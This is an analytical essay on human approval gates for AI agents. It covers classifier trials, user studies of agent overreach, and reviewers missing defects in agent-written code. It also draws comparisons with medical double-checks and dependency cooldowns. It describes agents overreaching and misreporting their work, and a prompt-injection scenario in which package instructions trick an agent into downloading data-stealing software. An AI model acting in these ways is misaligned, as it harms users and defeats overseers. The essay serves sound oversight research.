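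A person behind the classifier might do better than this with fewer prompts to answer. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan assumed a decline like the testers', with a floor of 20%, but the testers started below that floor. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh. The decline is also a little uncertain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

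The trial has other weaknesses besides Anthropic's commercial interest in the result and the fact that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. It planted only one type of fault, an obviously dangerous command, which the classifier's rules describe best. Commands that look reasonable but go beyond what the user meant are harder to catch. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of those, while the classifier in this trial missed 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic also gives no false-stop rate for either side in this trial, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-stop rate from staff sessions makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains the result, but that rate comes from the earlier version and from different commands.

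Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. This agrees with the trial, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose to approve each action may have been doing riskier work.

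Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He noted that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests, and the download could be a program that steals data. Because each command looks routine, Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person asked to approve the commands would probably let them through too.

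Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. However, Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against its latest models with the permission checks switched off. The classifier therefore had almost nothing to catch on these attacks, because the models themselves resisted nearly all of them. Willison prefers to limit what data and tools an agent can reach. In the formula for when a gate is worthwhile, this reduces the loss $L$ from a harmful action instead of trying to raise the catch rate $d$.

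### Asking about everything, something, or whatever the user chooses

Most people who will approve an agent's actions are not programmers. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who did not work in software and had each supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Yan preregistered the study by filing the planned measures and analyses before collecting the main data.

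Eleven of the actions were part of the assistant's tasks, such as booking a \$35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach. In these seven, the assistant proposed to call the airport, buy travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied all 18 actions. In the second, a language model screened the actions, so that 8 ran automatically and participants decided on the other 10, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside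 these categories and ran automatically.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides what to ask | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User writes the rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who answered every prompt (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time, because writing them took up much of the time participants saved on prompts.

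The rules protected so little because most of them only put off the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules of this kind, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that reached them through "ask" prompts, while only 15 ran automatically under "allow". They were prompted about 56 actions that they had said in advance an assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Yet participants felt about as much in control as the people in the other two groups.

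People were reluctant to commit themselves, as their choices about private information show. In that category, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without affecting the assigned tasks. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule. In real use, a "never" on private messages would also stop the assistant from finding an address that the user wants it to find.

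Yan randomly assigned only part of the sample. The rule-writing group was small, so Yan extended recruitment and put all the new participants in it. These late recruits made up 19 of its 35 members and may have differed from the people who signed up earlier. When Yan excluded them, the gap between the rule-writers and the group that answered every prompt grew to 25 points, so the late recruits don't seem to have caused it. But that comparison included only 16 rule-writers.

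Late recruitment doesn't affect the comparison between the other two designs. Participants who got 10 prompts blocked about as much overreach as those who got 18, although fewer prompts are supposed to make people more attentive. Seven of the first group's 10 prompts were overreach, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Fatigue may set in only after more than 18 prompts, in which case this study was too short to show any benefit from sending fewer.

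### Why people blocked 60% in one study and 14% in the other

People blocked about 60% of the overreach when Yan asked them about every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Neither study varied the conditions that might account for this difference, so the explanations below are inference.

Session length can't explain much of the difference. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in under two and a half minutes, while some of Anthropic's testers had already answered 50 when the dangerous command appeared. But even when the command appeared early in their sessions, the testers refused it only about 17% of the time, still far below 60%.

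The wording of the prompts probably mattered more. Yan described every action in plain language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", whereas a developer has to decode a shell command before judging it. Hightower (2026), who writes about running coding agents, describes prompts with eight lines of what look like random characters. It is unclear how well Anthropic's participants could read such commands, because the company's post calls them professional testers, while the chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. Still, Anthropic considered the planted commands clearly dangerous, so anyone able to read them should have had a fair chance of spotting the danger.

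The two studies also counted different kinds of fault. Turning down a \$25 lounge pass takes no expertise, and some people who did so may not have wanted one. Of the 34 people who answered every prompt, 27 refused the public post but only 4 refused the call to the airport, so Yan could have found a much higher or lower average with a different set of seven actions. The participants weren't refusing at random, though, since they let 94% of the required actions through.

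The biggest difference is probably what people thought their job was. Yan told participants that they were there to make decisions, like someone supervising a new assistant. Just before the task, Yan also asked them whether an assistant should buy extras, post updates or read messages without being asked. Seven of the 18 actions in the task were of this kind. Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Only one prompt in the session was a planted danger.

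The owner of the bookkeeping company faces both situations in one afternoon. When she approves her fortieth shell command, she is much like one of Anthropic's testers, but an email to 300 bookkeepers reaches her as a single request in plain language, and she can see what it would do. Her catch rate on the commands is therefore weak evidence of her catch rate on the emails.

### Faults inside finished work

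She also has to approve finished work, such as the new import feature. The prompt shows nothing dangerous in this case, because any fault is in the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of check with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests missed. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

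Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In one task, the agent's code should have subtracted members' refunds from their charges, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance would have been above zero. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have revealed it.

Participants made some check beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they examined something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised it in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came by other routes. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came from checks that were too general to find the fault. Requiring reviewers to run a test or leave a comment may therefore do little to improve a gate, since most of these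 participants would have met that requirement.

The results also varied widely by task and by person. Participants caught 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A gate that escalates only when reviewers say they are unsure would have let most of these defects through.

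Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for physical signs of careful checking. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither device reliably distinguished the defects they fixed from those they missed. Two simpler measures did, namely time on task and the share of that time spent not typing. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, and they were not typing for 62% and 43% of that time, respectively. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into fixing the defects they had found, so longer time on a task is partly a result of catching a defect as well as a cause. Even so, an owner could learn more from how long a reviewer takes than from an eye-tracker.

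A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failing tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds, reviewers at a gate where nearly everything is harmless would also become less alert, because they more easily forget the last bad item with each good one they see.

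### A better display made people surer, not more accurate

If reviewers run the wrong checks, a better display might point them to the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user and displays a running record, called a trace, of the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots.

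In the first study, participants worked with the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 finished attempts had a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a statement in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held two.

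The second study tested three ways of summarising the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format had its own tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants' own reasons also suggest that the format mattered. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Anthropic's classifier can't make this mistake because it never receives the agent's account of what it did.

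For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with links into the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported breakdown implies that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so their catch rate stayed at 54%. The gain came entirely from a drop in correct answers rejected by mistake (false stops), from two to none.

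With the new display, participants who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271, although with so few people the true difference could be zero. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. One cause may be that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display still put a green tick next to that requirement.

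All the participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. The researchers suggest that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. The 54% catch rate may also be higher than it would be in everyday use, since few people will repeat an agent's work just to approve it.

### Caught faults and protected people

These experiments all estimate the catch rate $d$, but the harm a gate prevents is $pdL$. The researchers set $p$, the share of harmful items, when they decided how many faults to plant. The loss $L$ from a missed fault was zero, since an ethical experiment can't let a dangerous command run or send an unwanted message to a real stranger. A gate can therefore have a high catch rate in a study like this and still prevent little harm. A reviewer who stops 14% of the commands that would expose clients' bank details protects outsiders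 more than one who stops 60% of unwanted lounge passes.

The studies also don't measure what a gate does besides catching faults. For example, Yan's scripted assistant proposed its seven cases of overreach whether or not anyone would review them. Only Anthropic ran a second check on the same items, so only its study gives a figure for marginal catch.

To measure harm to outsiders, a study would have to apply the review gate at random and compare the harm that reached them with and without it. For instance, a company could send a random half of its mailings through review while researchers counted how many recipients in each half complained or asked not to be contacted again.

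Yan's results offer one hint about how reviewers treat outsiders. Of 34 people, 27 refused the public post, which put the user's own privacy at risk, but only 4 refused the call to the airport, which took up someone else's time. This compares only two actions, and many participants may reasonably have thought the call useful, since airport staff answer such calls for a living. But if reviewers mainly notice what could hurt themselves, the owner will be better at protecting her own database than at stopping an unwanted email to 300 bookkeepers.

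## Trials from other fields: second checks, checklists and waiting periods

Medicine has come close to running the experiment that research on AI agents lacks, one that randomly assigns who gets a check and counts the harm to each group. The check is the second reading of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested what happens to women when most second readings stop.

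### Dropping most second readings

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a trial that compared reading with and without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists saw these marks only after a first look without them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The same 16 radiologists served both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

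The program never cleared a woman by itself, since at least one radiologist read every examination. It decided only who got a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and which were found before the next screening or within two years. The fourth row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

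| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised about as many false alarms. Interval cancers matter most for judging whether dropping the second reading hurt anyone, because they are the cancers that got past every check. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but the true difference could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided before the trial to accept up to 20% more, so the result only just met their standard. It makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely but doesn't show that the new procedure reduces them.

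Gommers and colleagues also report that the share of cancers caught at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This rise is hard to interpret because radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the reported rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Two random groups of this size should contain similar numbers of tumours, so many tumours like the extra ones probably went undetected in the control group throughout follow-up. Finding such a tumour early can save a woman's life or lead to treatment for something that would never have harmed her. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* leans towards a real benefit, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

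Gates in AI workflows have the same problem. An owner can calculate a catch rate only from the faults that someone eventually finds. If a better check finds previously unknown faults, the old catch rate was an overestimate.

### Why most second readings added so little

Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings.

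Those cancers are probably concentrated in the examinations with the highest risk scores. Earlier studies of the same program found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers in the top tenth of scores. If the second reader's extra finds follow the same pattern, a second reading finds one more cancer in about 260 examinations in the top tenth, but only one in at least 16,000 among the rest. The trial kept the second readings that were more likely to find a cancer and dropped the others, largely in line with the theory that only the riskiest items should be reviewed.

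But the trial did more than remove second readings. The AI also marked suspicious areas and gave radiologists a risk rating for each examination, and they were instructed to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. These aids may have helped radiologists find more cancers than they missed without the second readings, so the trial doesn't support dropping second readings without adding the AI. Similarly, if an owner removes her approval step when she installs an automatic check and nothing goes wrong, she learns that the new arrangement works, but little about what her approval contributed.

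### When the second checker misses the same things

A second check adds most when its misses are independent of the first one's. Suppose two checkers each miss a share $m$ of faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The second checker then catches an additional share of all faults equal to

$$(1-\rho)\,m(1-m).$$

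If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, the second checker catches another 16% of all faults and 4% get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches another 8%. If the correlation is 1, the second checker adds nothing, even though she would catch 80% of faults working alone.

Mammogram readers seem to be far from independent. In MASAI's control group, screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.76 surfaced later. If the second reader added 0.44, the typical figure in the meta-analysis, the first reader found about 4.6, or two-thirds of the known cancers. An independent second reader with the same skill would find two-thirds of the rest, or about 1.5 per 1,000, more than three times as many as the 0.44. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different screening programmes, but the gap is large.

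One possible reason is that readers influence each other. In the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second reader normally sees the first reader's assessment. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, which added an AI as an independent third reader. The radiologists didn't see the AI's result, and an examination with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading.

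The other reason is that both readers look at the same image. Lång and colleagues report that only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Independent reading doesn't help if the tumour isn't visible in the image. Likewise, two engineers who separately approve "python3 setup.py" will both miss what is inside the script unless one of them opens it. A second reviewer can therefore add more by looking at different evidence than by independently reviewing the same prompt.

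### Nurses who check together

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse determines the correct drug, dose and patient on her own. In a primed check, the first nurse tells her the answer or shows her the calculation, and she confirms it.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of them and an independent check for only 36. Errors were about as common when nurses completed these mandatory checks as when they skipped or didn't finish them. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it.

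The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work. The voluntary checks may have succeeded because nurses asked for help when they had a real doubt, or because more careful nurses asked more often. Still, a hospital that counted completed double checks would have reported that nurses followed the rule over 90% of the time, even though almost none of them checked in a way that could catch a colleague's mistake independently.

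*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in the review hadn't defined independent checking or measured how often staff did it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to a patient, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the step they completed most often.

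One remedy is to require fewer checks. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of newborn wards, found that wards that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, those most dangerous if something goes wrong, detected errors better than wards that double-checked every drug. The wards may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that fewer checks made staff more careful. But the result fits the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' advice, quoted in the paper, to use double checks selectively so that they don't become a ritual.

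An AI agent can prime a reviewer just as a colleague can. If the approval screen introduces a command as "routine clean-up of temporary files", the reviewer reads the command with that description already in mind. She could instead work out what the command would delete before reading the agent's explanation.

### Why one checklist study found so much more than another

A checklist is meant to prevent skipped steps by listing them. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, who the patient is, where the surgeon will cut and that someone has counted the sponges.

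*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied patients in eight hospitals around the world, about 3,700 before the hospitals introduced the checklist and about 4,000 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so part of the gain could have come from other improvements in the same months, or from staff knowing that researchers were watching them.

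Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) studied 101 of them. It compared over 100,000 operations from the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with a similar number from the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with a halving like the one in the first study.

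In an editorial in the same journal, the surgeon Lucian Leape replied that the Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick the boxes while the surgeon is still washing his hands. In Leape's view, the benefit comes from the team stopping to talk, and three months was too short to see it. Getting teams to do this requires training and the surgeons' support.

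The reply is plausible, given how rarely Westbrook's nurses did the independent checks their hospital seemed to require. But the checklist's defenders can also use it to dismiss any bad result, by saying that the hospital didn't use the checklist properly. To settle the matter, researchers would have to observe how each team uses it and see whether the teams that stop and talk have fewer deaths, ideally after assigning the training at random. Ontario's patients also started with a much lower death rate than those in the first study, so there may have been fewer deaths for any checklist to prevent.

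Whichever explanation is right, the Ontario result is the better guide to what happens when an organisation simply orders people to complete a check. If the company in the bookkeeping example required its owner to tick "I have checked for personal data" before each approval, she would soon tick it automatically. If she had to name the tables a command will change, she would find it harder to answer without looking, and someone could later compare her answer with what the command did.

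### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even a reviewer who carries out every step may miss more harmful items when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only 1 screen in 100 did. They had grown used to answering "no" and stopped searching sooner.

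The catch rate at a review gate therefore depends on the share of items that are harmful. If that share falls from 50% to 1%, the reviewer catches a smaller proportion of the harmful items. Adding an automatic check before her review can have this effect, and it also leaves her the faults that are hardest to see.

In later experiments, reported in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could take back an answer they had just given, and most of the effect disappeared. Many of the misses had apparently been hasty key presses by people who noticed the target a moment too late. If this also happens at review gates, a short "undo" period after each approval could be an easy way to recover some of the misses.

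Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that this wasn't enough in a harder task resembling luggage screening, and called low prevalence "a stubborn source of errors" in their title. Giving people short bursts of searching, with common targets and feedback on each answer, did help. Rare targets had mainly made people more inclined to say "no", rather than less able to tell a target from other objects, so pushing them back towards "yes" also brings more false alarms.

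Seeded tests could provide such bursts at a review gate, and improve the catch rate as well as measure it, if reviewers learn right away which planted items they missed. But if a tenth of the items in a test are planted, the measured catch rate will probably be higher than on ordinary days, when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. Planting very few items makes the measurement more accurate but does less to keep reviewers alert.

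Triage makes rare targets even rarer for some reviewers. If the pattern from the earlier studies held in MASAI, fewer than 1 in 1,000 examinations in the single-reading pile contained a cancer that screening would find, compared with about 1 in 18 in the double-reading pile. Radiologists knew which pile they were reading and could have grown careless with the safer one. The trial's results already include any such effect, which was not large enough to cause a clear rise in interval cancers.

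### Waiting until a buyer changes their mind

A waiting period is a gate with no reviewer who could get tired or copy a colleague. Some American states make handgun buyers wait several days before they can take the gun home. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared gun deaths from 1970 to 2014 across states as these laws were adopted and repealed. They estimate that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

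States that choose to introduce a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so the researchers also examined 1994 to 1998, when a federal law imposed waiting periods on states that hadn't chosen them. They again found fewer gun deaths. The data don't record buyers' intentions, but the natural explanation is that violent and suicidal impulses often pass within days, so some people no longer wanted to use the gun by the time they could have picked it up.

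This depends on the buyer's intention fading. Waiting overnight changes neither a command in an approval queue nor the agent that wrote it, but the person who started the agent might calm down. If the owner ordered the 300 emails an hour after losing a customer to a rival, she may see them differently after a night's sleep. She wouldn't reconsider one of the day's sixty routine commands in the same way.

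### Waiting for someone else to find the attack

A pause can also help by giving other people time to discover a problem. Modern programs depend on packages, pieces of software that volunteers and companies publish in public registries, and automated tools install new versions as they appear. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version, which these tools then spread. In September 2025, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, an attacker did this with around a dozen packages that people download more than 2 billion times a week. The registry removed the malicious versions after about two hours.

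A dependency cooldown is a waiting period before adopting a new version of a software dependency. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts how the programmer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In a passage quoted by *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), he counted eight that were discovered in less than a week. Waiting seven days would have kept out those eight, and waiting 14 days would have kept out all but one of the ten. He concluded that cooldowns are free and easy and could reduce exposure by 80% to 90%.

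With only ten attacks, the true share that people discover within a week could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because an attack that nobody has discovered can't be on the list. GitHub's review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 also found that a cooldown could have stopped most of the short-lived ones, but it too leaves out undiscovered attacks. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a backdoor that lies dormant, a maintainer who sabotages their own package or a compromised build system.

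The delay from a waiting period is easier to see than the benefit. In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, Jurković (2026) describes a seven-day wait at his company for new releases from two large registries. In its first twelve days, the wait blocked 71 downloads, and the ones he looked at were all normal releases. These false stops did little harm because the developers could use an older version and get the new one a few days later. Twelve days without catching an attack is also little evidence of whether the wait is worthwhile, since attacks on packages that a given company uses are rare.

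Waiting leaves users exposed when the new version fixes a security hole. In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for its update tool, Dependabot, but exempted security updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Readers of Brockmeier's article argued over how far anyone can trust such exemptions. One pointed out that language models make it quick to work out from a fix how to attack users who haven't installed it, so users need it at once. But if a maintainer can mark a release as urgent, so can someone who has stolen the maintainer's password. Another reader replied that a public security notice would draw attention that an attacker doesn't want.

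Few projects seem to tune their cooldowns to such trade-offs. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by April 2026, before it became the default. Most chose seven days, and fewer than a tenth used settings that distinguish large updates from small ones. Of the 75 adoptions motivated only by security, 43 followed an automated warning. The study did not measure how many attacks cooldowns stop. It excluded one project whose cooldown had no effect because the setting's name was mistyped.

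### Does somebody have to be hacked first?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, software developer Cal Paterson argues that people who use cooldowns rely on others to install malicious versions first, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, he argues, nobody would raise the alarm and the attack would succeed a week later. Similarly, *on dependency cooldowns* objects that past attacks can't show how well cooldowns would work once they became standard.

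Woodruff replied that security companies, not victims, find most attacks. These companies scan new packages because they earn money from finding malware quickly, and they would do so even if no one had installed the packages. He also thinks some people will always want the newest version.

The disagreement comes down to how people discover attacks. Suppose scanners and maintainers discover a malicious version at a rate of $a$ per day. People who install it would discover it at a rate of $b$ per day if nobody waited, and at $b(1-s)$ if a share $s$ of users wait. If these rates stay constant over time, a cooldown of $W$ days has a catch rate of

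$$d = 1 - e^{-(a + b(1-s))W}.$$

Suppose the wait is seven days and discovery takes one day on average when nobody else waits, so that $a + b = 1$. The catch rate is then 99.9% when nobody else waits. When everyone waits, it drops to 97% if scanners account for half of the discovery rate, and to 30% if they account for only 5%. Past attacks that were found within a day are consistent with either case, so the speed of discovery alone can't show whether Woodruff or Paterson is right. Someone would have to record who found each attack and whether it had harmed them.

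Paterson would move the wait to the registry, which would hold every new version for some days before releasing it to the public. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. An upload queue is fairer, because nobody unknowingly tests new versions for others, and developers can't forget to switch it on. But it makes everyone wait, which is the case $s = 1$ in the formula, so it protects people only if scanners, volunteers and maintainers find attacks without relying on victims to reveal them.

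Paterson's best suggestion addresses this by having the registry notify a package's maintainers whenever a release enters the queue. In most of these attacks the whole release is unauthorised, so a maintainer who gets a notice about a version she never published knows at once that something is wrong, without reading any code. Woodruff agreed that upload queues would be better than cooldowns, but doubted that registries could easily take instant publication away now that people are used to it.

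A pause before the 300 emails lacks most of these advantages. A waiting package is public and security companies have a reason to examine it, whereas the emails sit in an outbox where nobody else can see them. The owner could send ten first and wait for replies, which might reveal a mistake before it reaches the other 290 people. Paterson's objection would still apply, because the ten would be testers who never volunteered, but the owner would be taking up far less of other people's time.

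### How far these results apply to AI agents

The arithmetic of overlapping checks applies to any workflow because it doesn't depend on the type of fault. The actual overlap must be measured separately for each workflow. Anthropic's trial measured it for only one type of fault. If both checks are language models, they may miss some of the same faults because they learned from similar data.

MASAI's result is harder to apply to the approval of agents' commands. Of its 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. The person approving an agent's commands may have no training in shell commands. The trial also relied on a risk score that earlier studies had tested against thousands of known outcomes. An owner who copies the triage without a comparable score may end up giving harmful commands less review.

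The kinds of cancer in a population change slowly, and tumours don't become harder to detect in response to screening. But an agent's faults can change overnight with a new model, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page can keep rewriting them until they get through. A catch rate measured last year may therefore be a poor guide to how well the gate works this year. A screening programme can also match the number of women it invites to the number of radiologists it has, whereas an agent can produce as many requests in an afternoon as its owner allows.

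The greatest difference may be that misses are easier to detect in cancer screening. When screening overlooks a tumour, the woman often sees a doctor within two years, so the Swedish researchers could count the failures of both procedures. Nobody records the minutes the bookkeepers lose, and a reader misled by an invented product test may never find out. An owner who wanted a trial like MASAI would have to ask the bookkeepers and readers, because her own records would show no harm whether she kept the gate or removed it.

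## Records of deployed systems: what happens to review as AI output grows

Few organisations will run a trial like MASAI, so most have to judge their review gates from the logs their software already keeps. Those logs measure speed much better than harm. The number of finished changes and the hours until approval measure speed. The share of changes that a person reviewed or commented on is only a rough measure of attention, since people can click without reading. Reversed changes and accident reports capture only harm that somebody noticed and had a reason to record.

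### Who still answers Claude Code's prompts

In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans. These data are mostly about users' attention. Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) cites the earlier approval figure of 93% and concludes that manual approval had already lost value in practice, but an approval rate alone doesn't establish that.

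The approval rate does measure how often a prompt changes the agent's actions. At a 97% approval rate, users reject about one prompt in 33. If each prompt takes ten seconds, they spend five and a half minutes per rejection, whether or not the rejected command was harmful. They reject about one plan in every two or three, so a stop at the planning stage redirects the agent far more often.

Many users have removed the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can then run whatever code the agent gives it. These may be shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so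 either nearly half of all users or about a quarter had in effect switched the gate off for shell commands.

At some point, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips all prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Experience seems to make users more willing to skip approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved actions automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

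Either approval fatigue or good judgement could explain these choices. A rule that lets the agent rerun the project's own tests without approval may remove a gate that only caused delay, but one that lets it run any Python code removes protective prompts along with useless ones.

The rules also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. Once users allow routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier, and users should reject a larger share of them. The approval rate rose instead, so something else must have outweighed this effect.

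### Six harmful sessions out of how many?

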